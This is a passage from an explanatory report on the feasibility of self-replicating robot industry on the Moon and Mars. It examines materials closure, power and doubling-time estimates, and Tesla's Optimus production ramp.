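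The closure figure usually quoted from the study, 90–96%, came from earlier work on space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% would arrive from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Metzger (2016), however, puts the study's closure at 80% in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*.

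The NASA team did make its own calculation of whether lunar soil contains enough of each chemical element. For any element, the mass of soil needed per kilogram of finished factory is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the highest R decides how much soil it must dig.

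R depends heavily on how many elements the factory uses. The team's design uses 18 and has an R of 45, so a 100-tonne copy needs 4,500 tonnes of soil. For a factory with the mixture of 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s, R is 2,984, and a copy needs nearly 300,000 tonnes. Reaching more than 90% closure takes only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, so nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent.

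This result is useful for choosing materials, but it is based only on how much of each element is available. A tonne of lunar soil contains about 200 kg of silicon, but a factory might not be able to turn any of it into a processor.

### Starting with cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to avoid landing a complete factory. The four researchers, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, would send machines that can't copy themselves. Those machines would build heavier, less efficient ones out of poor alloys, and later generations would improve on them. The researchers compare the plan to starting with 1700s technology and catching up with the 2000s within a few decades.

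The first landing delivers about 7.7 tonnes of equipment: five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, power equipment and three humanoid "robonauts". People on Earth control the robots at first, but the robots become more independent with each generation.

The imports shrink in stages. The second generation still gets its electronics from Earth as finished boxes. The third makes its own circuit boards and the robots' structural parts, but imports chips, cameras, motors and sensors. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, but runs them with imported chips. The fifth makes chips, though with fewer transistors than those from Earth, and the sixth makes everything.

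With two-year generations, the model ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoids after 12 tonnes have been landed. If manufacturing runs at full speed, it ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoids after 41 tonnes have been landed.

These results suggest a rough size for the system in Musk's August post. Metzger and colleagues' two cases work out to 0.4 and 2.6 tonnes of equipment per humanoid. At those ratios, an industry with a million robots would have between 400,000 and 2.6 million tonnes of equipment. The robots, at about 60 kg each, would weigh 60,000 tonnes.

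Electronics is the weak point. In the model, the Moon's share of electronics production rises from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100%. Metzger and colleagues describe these figures as targets and did not derive them from a design for a lunar chip plant. They expected that after a couple more decades of progress in dexterity, vision and autonomy, robots would be able to build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. The plan may work if they are right, but the model assumes this step, so it can't be evidence for it.

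They also decline to call the result a self-replicator. Each generation builds something more advanced than itself, and specialised sites trade with one another, so a single laboratory might supply chips to the whole Moon. This is how industry works on Earth, and it is probably more practical. It also means that one complete system may never finish a copy of itself.

### Ellery's programme

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, instead redesigns the machines so that they can be built from lunar materials. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, he writes that "the only way to achieve closure" is to use fewer materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes.

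Ellery starts with the electric motor, because printers, lathes, pumps, diggers and robot arms are largely arrangements of motors. His group first tried a motor driven by nickel-titanium wires, which contract when heated. A version with printed plastic parts had too much friction. A metal version worked, but it could turn only about once a second because the wires had to cool between contractions. The group then tried a more ordinary motor with a core made of layers of silicon steel and plastic. It printed the steel layers, but joined them with struts that would let wasteful currents flow through the core. Ellery expected development to take a long time but saw no fundamental obstacle.

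His motor uses coils instead of the permanent magnets found in many others, because he considers high-performance magnets unrealistic to make from lunar material. He also rules out modern chips. A chip plant costs around $10 billion, uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, and is in his view "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. He would instead use vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers. One such tube served in a BBC transmitter for 232,592 hours. He would wire together simple circuits that act as artificial neurons, and print a separate network for each task. His group built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles.

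Ellery proposes generating electricity by using focused sunlight to heat a metal surface until it gives off electrons, a process that converts perhaps 10% of the heat. Flywheels would store energy for the lunar night. Iron would replace aluminium in most structures.

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who has worked in industrial process engineering, is sceptical of the whole idea. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), he points out that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. Ores on Earth are separated using water, air and gravity, and wire needs insulation, which usually comes from the petrochemical industry. He suspects that shrinking a chip plant to fit into a seed "may be the entire problem".

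Some of these objections have at least partial answers. Marinko was writing about probes that land on asteroids, but the Moon and Mars have enough gravity for some kinds of separation. The NASA team's plans include a kiln for heat-resistant materials and aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt. Ellery worked out a chemical route to silicone insulation. Methane and steam yield carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which combine into methanol. Hydrochloric acid turns the methanol into chloromethane, which reacts with silicon over a copper catalyst. Adding water to the product gives silicone and returns the acid for reuse. In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted readers' corrections about carbon, which is found in organic material in some meteorites and is abundant on Saturn's moon Titan.

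But Marinko asked for a full process flowsheet that takes even one metal from raw rock to finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. Neither a block diagram nor a list of reactions meets that request.

Ellery's later replies to critics deal mostly with copying. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions over many generations, and that precise measurement and calibration can keep the parts within tolerance. These are sensible ways to help a factory that can already make all its parts keep making them well, but they don't address whether it can make them all from local material in the first place.

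His group has also extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil in the laboratory and 3D-printed it into hardware, according to *Cosmic Clue*, an article on his work. Ellery is confident enough to have titled a 2022 paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*.

His design also has gaps. It needs tungsten for the tubes and cutting tools, and selenium for light sensors, but by the NASA team's figures, a tonne of soil from the Moon's dark plains contains only about a third of a gram of each. Getting a kilogram of either would take more than 3,000 tonnes of soil, so he would need a richer source. He hopes to find scarce metals such as nickel and cobalt where metallic asteroids have hit the Moon.

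The design also deliberately lacks full closure. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, and Ellery would import them as salt so that people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding it. This control would not work on Mars, because the soil there contains plenty of chlorine.

### An Optimus, part by part

Tesla has not published a full parts list for Optimus, but the main materials in a modern humanoid are well known. The NASA team's figures for the dark lunar plains, with its assumed recovery of 93%, give the amount of soil that would yield one kilogram of each element:

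| Element | Typical use in a humanoid | Lunar soil per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | chips, electrical steel | 5 kg |
| Iron | gears, bearings, motor cores | 8 kg |
| Aluminium | frame, housings | 16 kg |
| Nickel | alloys, some batteries | 6.4 tonnes |
| Carbon | plastics, battery electrodes | 10 tonnes |
| Cobalt | some batteries and magnets | 27 tonnes |
| Neodymium | motor magnets | 28 tonnes |
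| Dysprosium | heat-resistant magnets | 70 tonnes |
| Copper | windings, wires, battery foil | 75 tonnes |
| Lithium | battery | 83 tonnes |
| Boron | motor magnets | 225 tonnes |

**Frame.** Aluminium, magnesium, iron and titanium are common in lunar soil, but they are tightly bound to oxygen. A factory could free them with acid and electricity, or by passing a current through molten soil. Martian rocks also contain plenty of iron and aluminium. Early alloys would probably be poor. Metzger and colleagues allow for this by making their second generation of machines two and a half times as heavy, which would be awkward for a walking robot even in low gravity.

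**Motors and magnets.** The strongest compact motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, often with some dysprosium. Optimus depends on such magnets, and Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls were affecting its production. A few regions of the Moon are richer in rare earths than the rest, but Ellery thinks the difference is too small to help, and no mission has found a mineable deposit on Mars. Separating rare earths from one another also takes many chemical steps. A motor with coils in place of magnets would need no rare earths, but it would be heavier and produce more heat. Aluminium can replace copper in the windings, but they have to be thicker.

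Gears and bearings need hardened steel, which is made from iron, a little carbon and usually some chromium. Both worlds can supply these ingredients, but shaping the steel is harder. Precision gears have tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the factory needs grinding machines, measuring instruments and heat-treatment furnaces, all of which contain precise parts themselves. Few suppliers on Earth can make such gears well.

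**Battery.** The prototype Tesla presented in 2022 had a 2.3 kWh battery. A lithium-ion battery that size contains roughly a quarter of a kilogram of lithium, a couple of kilograms of graphite, metal foils, a plastic separator and a carbon-based electrolyte with a fluorine salt. The Moon has all these elements, but little carbon outside its polar ice. Mars has carbon in its air, but nobody has found lithium ore there. A sodium battery would be easier to source, since a kilogram of sodium takes less than 400 kg of lunar soil.

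**Sensors.** Optimus sees with cameras, whose image sensors are chips. Position and force sensors can be much simpler. Ellery suggests variable resistors and quartz crystals. The factory would have to grow the crystals from silica because the Moon has no natural quartz. Glass for lenses would be easy to melt but hard to grind accurately.

**Polymers.** Insulation, seals, circuit boards, cable sheaths and lubricants nearly all contain carbon. Soil from the lunar plains has about 100 grams of carbon per tonne. The Moon's polar ice is a better source, and Metzger and colleagues rely on it. Silicones would stretch the supply, because common silicone is about a third carbon by weight, while polyethylene is 86%. Mars has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and water ice, and chemists already know how to make plastics from those.

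Computer chips are made from silicon, which is the second most abundant element in lunar soil and is common on Mars. But a chip plant needs almost perfectly pure silicon, along with tiny amounts of many other elements, ultrapure water, light-sensitive chemicals, special gases and the machines to use them. The most advanced type of lithography machine weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed factory.

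Vacuum tubes could not replace a modern chip's transistors one for one. A chip that Tesla introduced in 2019 for its cars has about 6 billion transistors. If a tube replaced each one and needed just one watt to stay hot, the robot's computer would draw 6 GW, six times as much as Musk allotted to a million robots in his August post. Ellery doesn't propose a direct swap, and his small networks might be enough for a digger or a lathe, but they could not replace the large neural networks that control a humanoid.

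For a rough total, suppose a 60 kg robot contains 3 kg of copper, 5 kg of carbon, 250 grams of lithium and 300 grams of neodymium. Copper would require the most soil, about 224 tonnes of ordinary lunar soil per robot. A million robots would need 224 million tonnes, which would leave a pit 3 metres deep and nearly 7 km on each side. If aluminium replaced the copper, carbon would require the most soil, and the total would fall to about 52 million tonnes. Digging on this scale is a large job but not an absurd one for a million robots, though the processing plants would also have to handle all of the soil.

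A lunar Optimus would therefore probably have heavier alloys, different motors and a different battery. This doesn't necessarily count against Musk's claim, because the NASA team also allowed later factories to differ from the original. But substitution wouldn't work for the computer, because a robot with a much weaker one couldn't do the job of the robot it replaces.

### What makes a planet viable

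Freitas and Gilbreath define materials closure as a relationship between a particular machine and the soil that has to supply it. A factory that achieves closure on the lunar plains may not achieve it on Mars, where the minerals are different, or on Titan, where carbon compounds are everywhere but metal-bearing rock lies beneath a thick shell of ice.

Ellery infers that rocky bodies are broadly similar everywhere, which gives some reason for optimism about finding suitable material on distant planets. His evidence is debris from planetary bodies that has fallen onto several white dwarfs, the remnants of dead stars, within about 650 light-years of Earth. The debris is mainly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like the asteroids and moons of this solar system.

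But miners also need places where an element is much more concentrated than average. The Earth's crust contains little copper on average, and mines can operate because hot water and other geological processes have concentrated it. Ore with half a per cent copper yields a kilogram from about 200 kg of rock, while lunar soil takes several hundred times as much. Mars has had volcanoes and running water, so it may well have ores, but somebody would have to find them. The Moon has been much drier, so ores formed by water are less likely there.

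Metzger and colleagues doubt that robots could get everything they need in one part of the solar system. They expect metals to come mainly from the asteroid belt and volatile substances such as water from farther out, with transport between the two regions. If they are right, a mature robot industry would span several worlds, and few planets could support one alone.

"Any viable planet" can still have a definite meaning. A planet is viable for a given design if its accessible material contains every element the design uses, in forms its machines can extract with the power available. By that definition, the Moon's poles and Mars are plausible sites for a machine with simple enough material requirements, but nobody has shown that either is viable for an unmodified Optimus.

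### Importing the last few per cent

One compromise is to make the heavy parts locally and bring the rest from Earth. This works very well at first. If a 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, each imported tonne yields 25 tonnes of industry.

Imports become a problem as the systems multiply. After *n* doublings, one seed has become 2ⁿ systems, of which 2ⁿ − 1 are new. Each new system needs 4 tonnes of imports, so the total is 4 × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes.

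| Doublings | Systems | Total mass (tonnes) | Imports at 4 tonnes per copy | Imports at 100 kg per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 124 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | about 4,100 tonnes | 102 tonnes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | about 4.2 million tonnes | 105,000 tonnes |

If each ship landed 100 tonnes, ten doublings would take 41 landings and twenty would take about 42,000. For one shipload to cover all twenty doublings, each new factory could use only about 95 grams of imports.

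A limited supply from Earth would also stop the system's exponential growth. If Earth could deliver 4,000 tonnes a year and each copy needed 4 tonnes of that, the system could add at most 1,000 copies a year, whether it already had a thousand or a million. Metzger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where chips alone become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

This objection is weak for the early stages. Ten doublings give an industry of 100,000 tonnes, and chips are light. If the computing hardware in each robot weighed 1 kg, a million robots would need 1,000 tonnes, or ten of those landings. Metzger compares the approach with settlers who crossed an ocean without bringing whole factories and built up local industry over time. SpaceX also plans to ship chips to its lunar factories.

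In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), Jensen, a retired engineer, proposes sending four spider-like robots to an asteroid with a base station and several thousand circuit boards. The robots would use the boards to build 3,000 more robots, and make everything else with tools that resemble those of the 18th and 19th centuries. Once the boards ran out, they could keep building the station but could not make more robots. In his simulation, they turn the asteroid into the framework of a space station for 700,000 people in 12 years. This is only a simulation, but it illustrates how a fixed stock of imported chips could support a large project that has a definite end.

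An industry that had to keep multiplying, or that was too far away for regular deliveries, would need to make its own chips. It could begin with crude ones, as Metzger and colleagues suggest, and use them in furnaces and diggers while saving imported chips for its humanoids. But to make the humanoids' processors as well, it would have to reproduce most of today's chip industry, which by Marinko's count draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Nobody has designed a version small enough to send to another planet.

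## Power and the speed of growth

Musk's August post gave the size of his self-copying system but not how fast it would grow. A system that doubled every year could turn a million robots into a billion in ten years. One that doubled every 20 years would take two centuries, and its machines would probably wear out faster than it replaced them. A rough estimate from his figures suggests that 1 GW is far too little for a million robots and the industry they would have to run.

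### What sets the doubling time

If a system doubles in a time T, then N0 systems grow in a time t to

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

T depends on whatever runs short first. A system can't copy itself faster than its power supply can deliver the energy, its robots can do the work or its machines can make the parts. If it needs imported chips and they arrive at a fixed rate, its growth eventually stops being exponential.

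Machine throughput also limits how fast the system can grow. The 3D printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues planned their lunar industry made only 0.10–0.15 kg of parts an hour. At that rate, each generation of machines might need ten years to make the next. Adding printers helps less and less, because the system has to copy them too. Metzger's team preferred to print moulds and cast the parts in iron or aluminium, which they expected to raise output to 1 kg an hour.

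Breakdowns also slow growth. Suppose that each system makes *b* new systems a year and that a fraction *d* of all systems wears out each year. Then

T = ln 2 / (b − d) ≈ 0.69 / (b − d)

If a system takes two years to make a copy, *b* is 0.5. If its machines last ten years on average, *d* is 0.1 and the number of systems doubles every 1.7 years. If they last two and a half years, doubling takes 6.9 years. If they last two years, growth stops because machines fail as fast as the system makes them.

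American equipment loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures lose 2–4%, according to figures used in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series about how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Part of that loss is obsolescence, so physical wear on Earth is slower than these rates suggest. Wear on the Moon could be faster than on Earth because lunar dust is abrasive and the temperature swings are extreme.

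### One kilowatt per robot

Sharing 1 GW among a million robots gives each of them 1 kW. To double, the system has to make one more robot for each robot it has, plus that robot's share of the mines, refineries, factories and solar panels. If this comes to *m* kilograms, each kilogram takes *e* kilowatt-hours (kWh) to make, and each robot's share of the power is *p* kilowatts, then the energy alone takes

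T = m × e / p

hours. Take 50 kWh per kilogram as an illustration. If the system had to make 100 kg per robot, it would need 5,000 hours, or about 0.6 years. If it had to make 1,000 kg per robot, it would need 5.7 years. The robot weighs about 60 kg in both cases, so the factory's share of the mass decides the result. (T falls by about 30% if each new panel starts work at once instead of waiting for the rest of the copy.)

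Published figures point to less energy per kilogram but a heavy factory. Binder lists 13 MJ (3.6 kWh) for a kilogram of steel, 37 MJ (10 kWh) for copper and 76 MJ (21 kWh) for aluminium. These figures cover only materials made from ores on Earth. Metzger and colleagues' first set of lunar machines, which does everything from digging to printing, draws 64 kW and makes 4 kg of parts an hour, or 16 kWh per kilogram. The true figure would be higher, because this one leaves out the heat supplied by mirrors and the energy used to make the electronics, which come from Earth.

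Their two scenarios end with about 400 kg and 2,600 kg of factory equipment per humanoid. Adding the 60 kg robot brings *m* to 460 kg and 2,660 kg.

Sunlight lengthens these times. Metzger and colleagues assume that solar-powered industry could run for 70% of each lunar month near the poles, on peaks that are almost always in sunlight, and for 40% elsewhere on the Moon. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its sunlight is about 43% as strong, and night halves that again. If Musk's 1 GW is what the panels would produce in full sun at Earth's distance, the times are:

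| Site | Average share of 1 GW | 400 kg of equipment per robot | 2,600 kg of equipment per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant full sun | 100% | 0.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Lunar poles | 70% | 1.2 years | 6.9 years |
| Elsewhere on the Moon | 40% | 2.1 years | 12 years |
| Mars | about 21% | about 4 years | about 23 years |

The system could grow quickly on the Moon with the lighter factory. Copying the heavier one would take twelve years outside the polar peaks, so the system would shrink there if its machines lasted ten years.

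The table also leaves out nearly all the power needed to run the robots. Binder estimates that a working humanoid draws about 1 kW, which is all the power Musk allotted per robot. Metzger and colleagues' humanoids draw 0.4 kW. Even if they worked only when the panels were lit, powering them would lengthen the times in the first three rows by two-thirds. On Mars the panels would supply only about 0.43 kW per robot in daylight, so running these robots would leave almost no power for making new machines.

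Metzger and colleagues' first lunar set uses 64 kW and includes three humanoids, or about 21 kW per humanoid. The printers use 40 kW and the robots only 1.2 kW. At that ratio of total power to humanoids, a million humanoids would need about 21 GW.

Musk's system could still start with 1 GW if it built solar panels before anything else. Today's silicon panels take about a year on Earth to generate the energy that went into making them. If all the energy they generated went into making more panels, power could double in about eight months and reach 21 GW in about three years. This growth would take longer on the Moon or Mars. Starting with too little power would therefore delay growth rather than prevent it, if the panel factory was among the first things to land.

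The choice of materials could matter as much as the size of the factory. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals stop forming their own mineral grains below a threshold concentration, which is about 0.1% for copper. Below that threshold, the metal's atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Ordinary lunar soil contains about 0.0014% copper. If the multiplier applied to all the energy needed to produce copper, making the 3 kg for one robot would use up the robot's 1 kW for between four months and three and a half years. Aluminium has no such threshold, which would be a strong reason to use aluminium wiring in a lunar Optimus.

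Supplying a robot with 1 kW through the 354-hour lunar night would take 354 kWh of stored energy, about 150 times the capacity of the battery in the 2022 Optimus prototype. The robots could instead shut down at night, stay near the poles or use nuclear power. Ellery suggests that reactors like Magnox, an early British design, could be built from lunar resources. But the original Magnox cores each contained more than a thousand tonnes of graphite, and carbon is scarce on the Moon.

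### How fast robots could build industry on Earth

Most published doubling times are for Earth, which has ores, air and existing industry. They are estimates for an industrial explosion, a hypothesised period in which robots build more robots and factories, so physical production grows ever faster.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, machines that build with atomic precision copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, keeps the same stages and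 discusses the case for weekly doubling.

The estimates for the first and last stages are less certain. For the first, Davidson and Hadshar had to make an assumption about how much workers differ in ability. The researcher David Manheim objected that the best workers may be much further above average than a normal distribution implies, in which case good direction by AI would achieve more. For the last, Davidson and Hadshar drew on how fast living things reproduce. One reader said that nobody expects a cheetah's speed to limit a robot's, and wondered why they treated biological reproduction as an upper limit.

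Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, has since examined the second stage in much more detail. He used the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, which cover 398 industries in 2017, and calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. Then

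x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *Ax* is what the industries use up, such as the steel that goes into cars, and *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment. *K* is the equipment each industry needs per unit of output, so *gKx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. Only one value of *g* gives every industry a positive output, and it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. For an economy with a single product, it reduces to *b* − *d*. Binder calls it the Von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann also worked out how to find it.

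If plants run around the clock except for maintenance, *g* is 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. If robots and their computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, doubling would still take only a year and a half. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks.

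Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in this fastest-growing economy, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. As in the calculation for Musk's million robots, the rest of the industry determines the speed of growth.

The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines for such growth. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity output doubles about four years after full automation and doubles again about two years later. The number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years, and hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run around the clock.

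Musk forecasts faster growth. In September he predicted a billion robots within 10 years and 100 billion within 20 (Jin, 2026, *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет*). The second decade would require the number of robots to double every 18 months, which is within Binder's range. The first decade is harder because, if the world had 100,000 humanoids at the start, their number would have to double every nine months, beginning before robots can do most of the work.

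Better-chosen methods could speed up growth further. Binder's third part arrives at doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology. Some of the gain comes from leaving out offices and other things that only human workers need, and some from using cheap, short-lived machines. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years wastes material, because by the time it wears out the economy is about a billion times larger.

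The rest comes from older production methods. If labour had been free in both years, American industry could have grown more than twice as fast with the methods of 1947 as with those of 2017, because the older methods used more workers and less machinery. This supports Metzger and colleagues' plan to start lunar industry with crude machines. It also makes a large robot workforce look more sensible, since plentiful labour can partly replace equipment.

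Energy limits growth more than anything else in a solar-powered economy. With present-day panels, Binder's economy needs about 17 months to double. In his fourth part, he designs a panel for fast copying, made of thin plastic film that lasts one year. With these panels, the whole system, including storage, 1,000 km of power lines and the factories that make everything, could double in about 16 days. This is a design study, and its solar cells are not yet in large-scale production. The film is also mostly plastic, which would be awkward to make on the Moon.

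Today's factories give a useful comparison. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimated how quickly yearly output of various robots was growing:

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Yearly production of robotic arms, 2022–2025 | about 8 years |
| Yearly production of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months |
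| Yearly production of humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months |
| Automated economy with 2017 methods, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same with better-chosen methods | 4–8 months |
| Solar power system designed for fast copying | 10 days to a month |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | a couple of hours |

The first three rows measure something different from the rest. Humanoid production can double every six months because it is small (about 16,000 robots in 2025) and uses parts from the whole world economy. The automated economy also has to double its steel mills and power stations.

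Living things prove that matter can copy itself very quickly. But an alga only has to make more algae, and Binder points out that it can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Its tiny size also helps it copy itself quickly. An engineer who commented on the series argued that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink, and estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks. Optimus is the size of a person, so it doesn't have this advantage.

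### Objections to fast growth

Mining is probably a weak objection on Earth. It accounts for only about 1% of American output, and Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Oil is a greater problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it. The mining objection is much stronger on the Moon, where scarce metals may not occur in ores.

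Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. If machines could make *a* copies of themselves a year, but each copy started work only after a delay of *L* years, the growth rate would be the solution of

g = a × e^(−gL)

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) With *a* = 10 and no delay, the system would double every 25 days. A one-year delay lengthens that to nearly five months, and making the machines more productive would then help very little. For his main estimate, Binder assumed average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. These delays, together with more expensive mining and energy, lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to 14.

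These delays are optimistic but not absurd. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Denain and Rivière expect new robot factories to take six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The first builders on another planet would have no roads, suppliers or spare cranes.

Some critics doubt that anyone would want so much, and one reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That covers only three or four doublings. For growth beyond that, he relies on competition, since countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind those that reinvested it. In his illustration of how much people might choose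 to consume, doubling takes 2.2 years. A system on the Moon would not need consumers to grow, but its owner would have to want the growth.

Governments could also forbid or slow the growth. Binder accepts that regulation would cause delays but thinks a permanent halt unlikely, because production could move to any state or country that allowed it. This prediction is about politics, so the production tables can't support it. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

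Binder assumes in all his doubling times that machines can already do the work. He argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works on Earth, but there would be no spare workers on Mars. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. Somebody who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly criticised the whole series for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but including very little about how likely one is.

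The objection most relevant to Optimus is that production of some parts is slow to expand. One reader of Binder's series thought that advanced chip production could plausibly become the main bottleneck, but would probably not prevent fairly fast growth. Binder answered that chip plants are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long delays by building more plants early. But he had not studied the industry in detail, and in the fourth part of the series he concedes that chips, robots and other complex machines might limit growth more than energy does.

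The tightest mechanical bottleneck is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing factories could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they supplied no other customers. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, but hands as complex as Optimus's could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

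## Building Optimus in large numbers

Tesla has begun making Optimus on a line designed for a million robots a year, but output is several hundred a week, according to the latest published figures. People and conventional factory machinery build the robots. Tesla has not announced that any Optimus helps make another, so there is no sign yet of even the weakest form of replication, in which robots assemble robots from delivered parts.

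### The lines in California and Texas

Tesla put its first large Optimus line in the part of its Fremont factory that used to build the Model S and Model X. In its investor update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla still listed its Optimus lines in California and Texas as under construction. On 21 October, it changed the Fremont line's status to "early ramp" and announced its first humanoids built to mass-production standards. The Chinese journalist 易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla left the line's capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue.

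Musk told investors the same day that most of the line was in place. The line would take at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). At full rate, a robot would leave the line every 30 seconds, day and night. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, so Tesla and its suppliers would have to provide about 330 good parts a second.

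The Texas plant, near Austin, is meant to eventually make 10 million robots a year. According to 胡's *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难”* (2026), Tesla expected in July to start the plant in about the summer of 2027 with the fourth version of the robot, and to make more of that version's parts itself. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reported that construction had begun by the annual meeting on 3 December.

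Tesla doesn't disclose how many robots it has built. The best figures come from people who spoke to the technology news site The Information in September. According to IT之家's *曝特斯拉Optimus产量扩至原有规模约10倍，规模化量产难题仍未解决* (2026), which summarises the site's report, they said that Tesla made dozens of robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted an automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. An unconfirmed estimate quoted by IIoT World put the total at 1,000 to 1,200 by mid-2026. If that estimate is right and Tesla has made 200 to 500 a week since the start of August, it had built roughly 5,000 to 10,000 by early December. Fewer would still be in use, because Tesla retires old versions as new ones arrive.

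These robots are the third version, V3, and Tesla does not intend to sell them. According to The Information's sources, Tesla uses most of the current robots for testing, training and collecting data, and the version for customers must meet stricter durability and reliability standards.

At the December meeting Musk said he expected "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027. He did not say how many robots that meant. Making a million robots a year remains an eventual goal for Fremont, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), and in October he had warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027. He could therefore meet the 2027 target with far fewer than a million robots.

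Going from 300 robots a week to 20,000 takes about six doublings. If Tesla's output doubled every six months, as the world's output of humanoids recently has, it would reach that rate in the summer of 2029. To reach it by the end of 2027, Tesla would have to double output about every two and a half months from August 2026. Output grew faster than that between the spring and August, but from only a few dozen robots a week.

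### Ten thousand new parts

Musk blames the slow start on how much of the robot is new. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in January 2026 that the speed of a production ramp is inversely proportional to the number of new parts and steps, and that nearly everything in Optimus is new. A carmaker that needs seats or brakes can buy them from established suppliers. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk told investors in July, according to a transcript from AllMind. Tesla has had to set up suppliers or make the parts itself.

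The scarcest part then sets the pace. If each robot needs *n*₁ of one part, *n*₂ of another and so on, and Tesla can get *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on in a year, the most robots it can build that year is

Q = the smallest of s₁/n₁, s₂/n₂, s₃/n₃, …

Small defects also add up. Suppose each of the 10,000 parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault serious enough to stop the robot. Only about 37% of robots would have no such fault (0.9999^10,000). Raising that share to 99% would require reducing the chance per part to about one in a million. A real production line would do better because inspection catches many faults earlier, but engineers can't fix 20,000 robots a week by hand as they can a prototype. Musk told shareholders that production at scale is 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype, according to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (克雷西, 2026).

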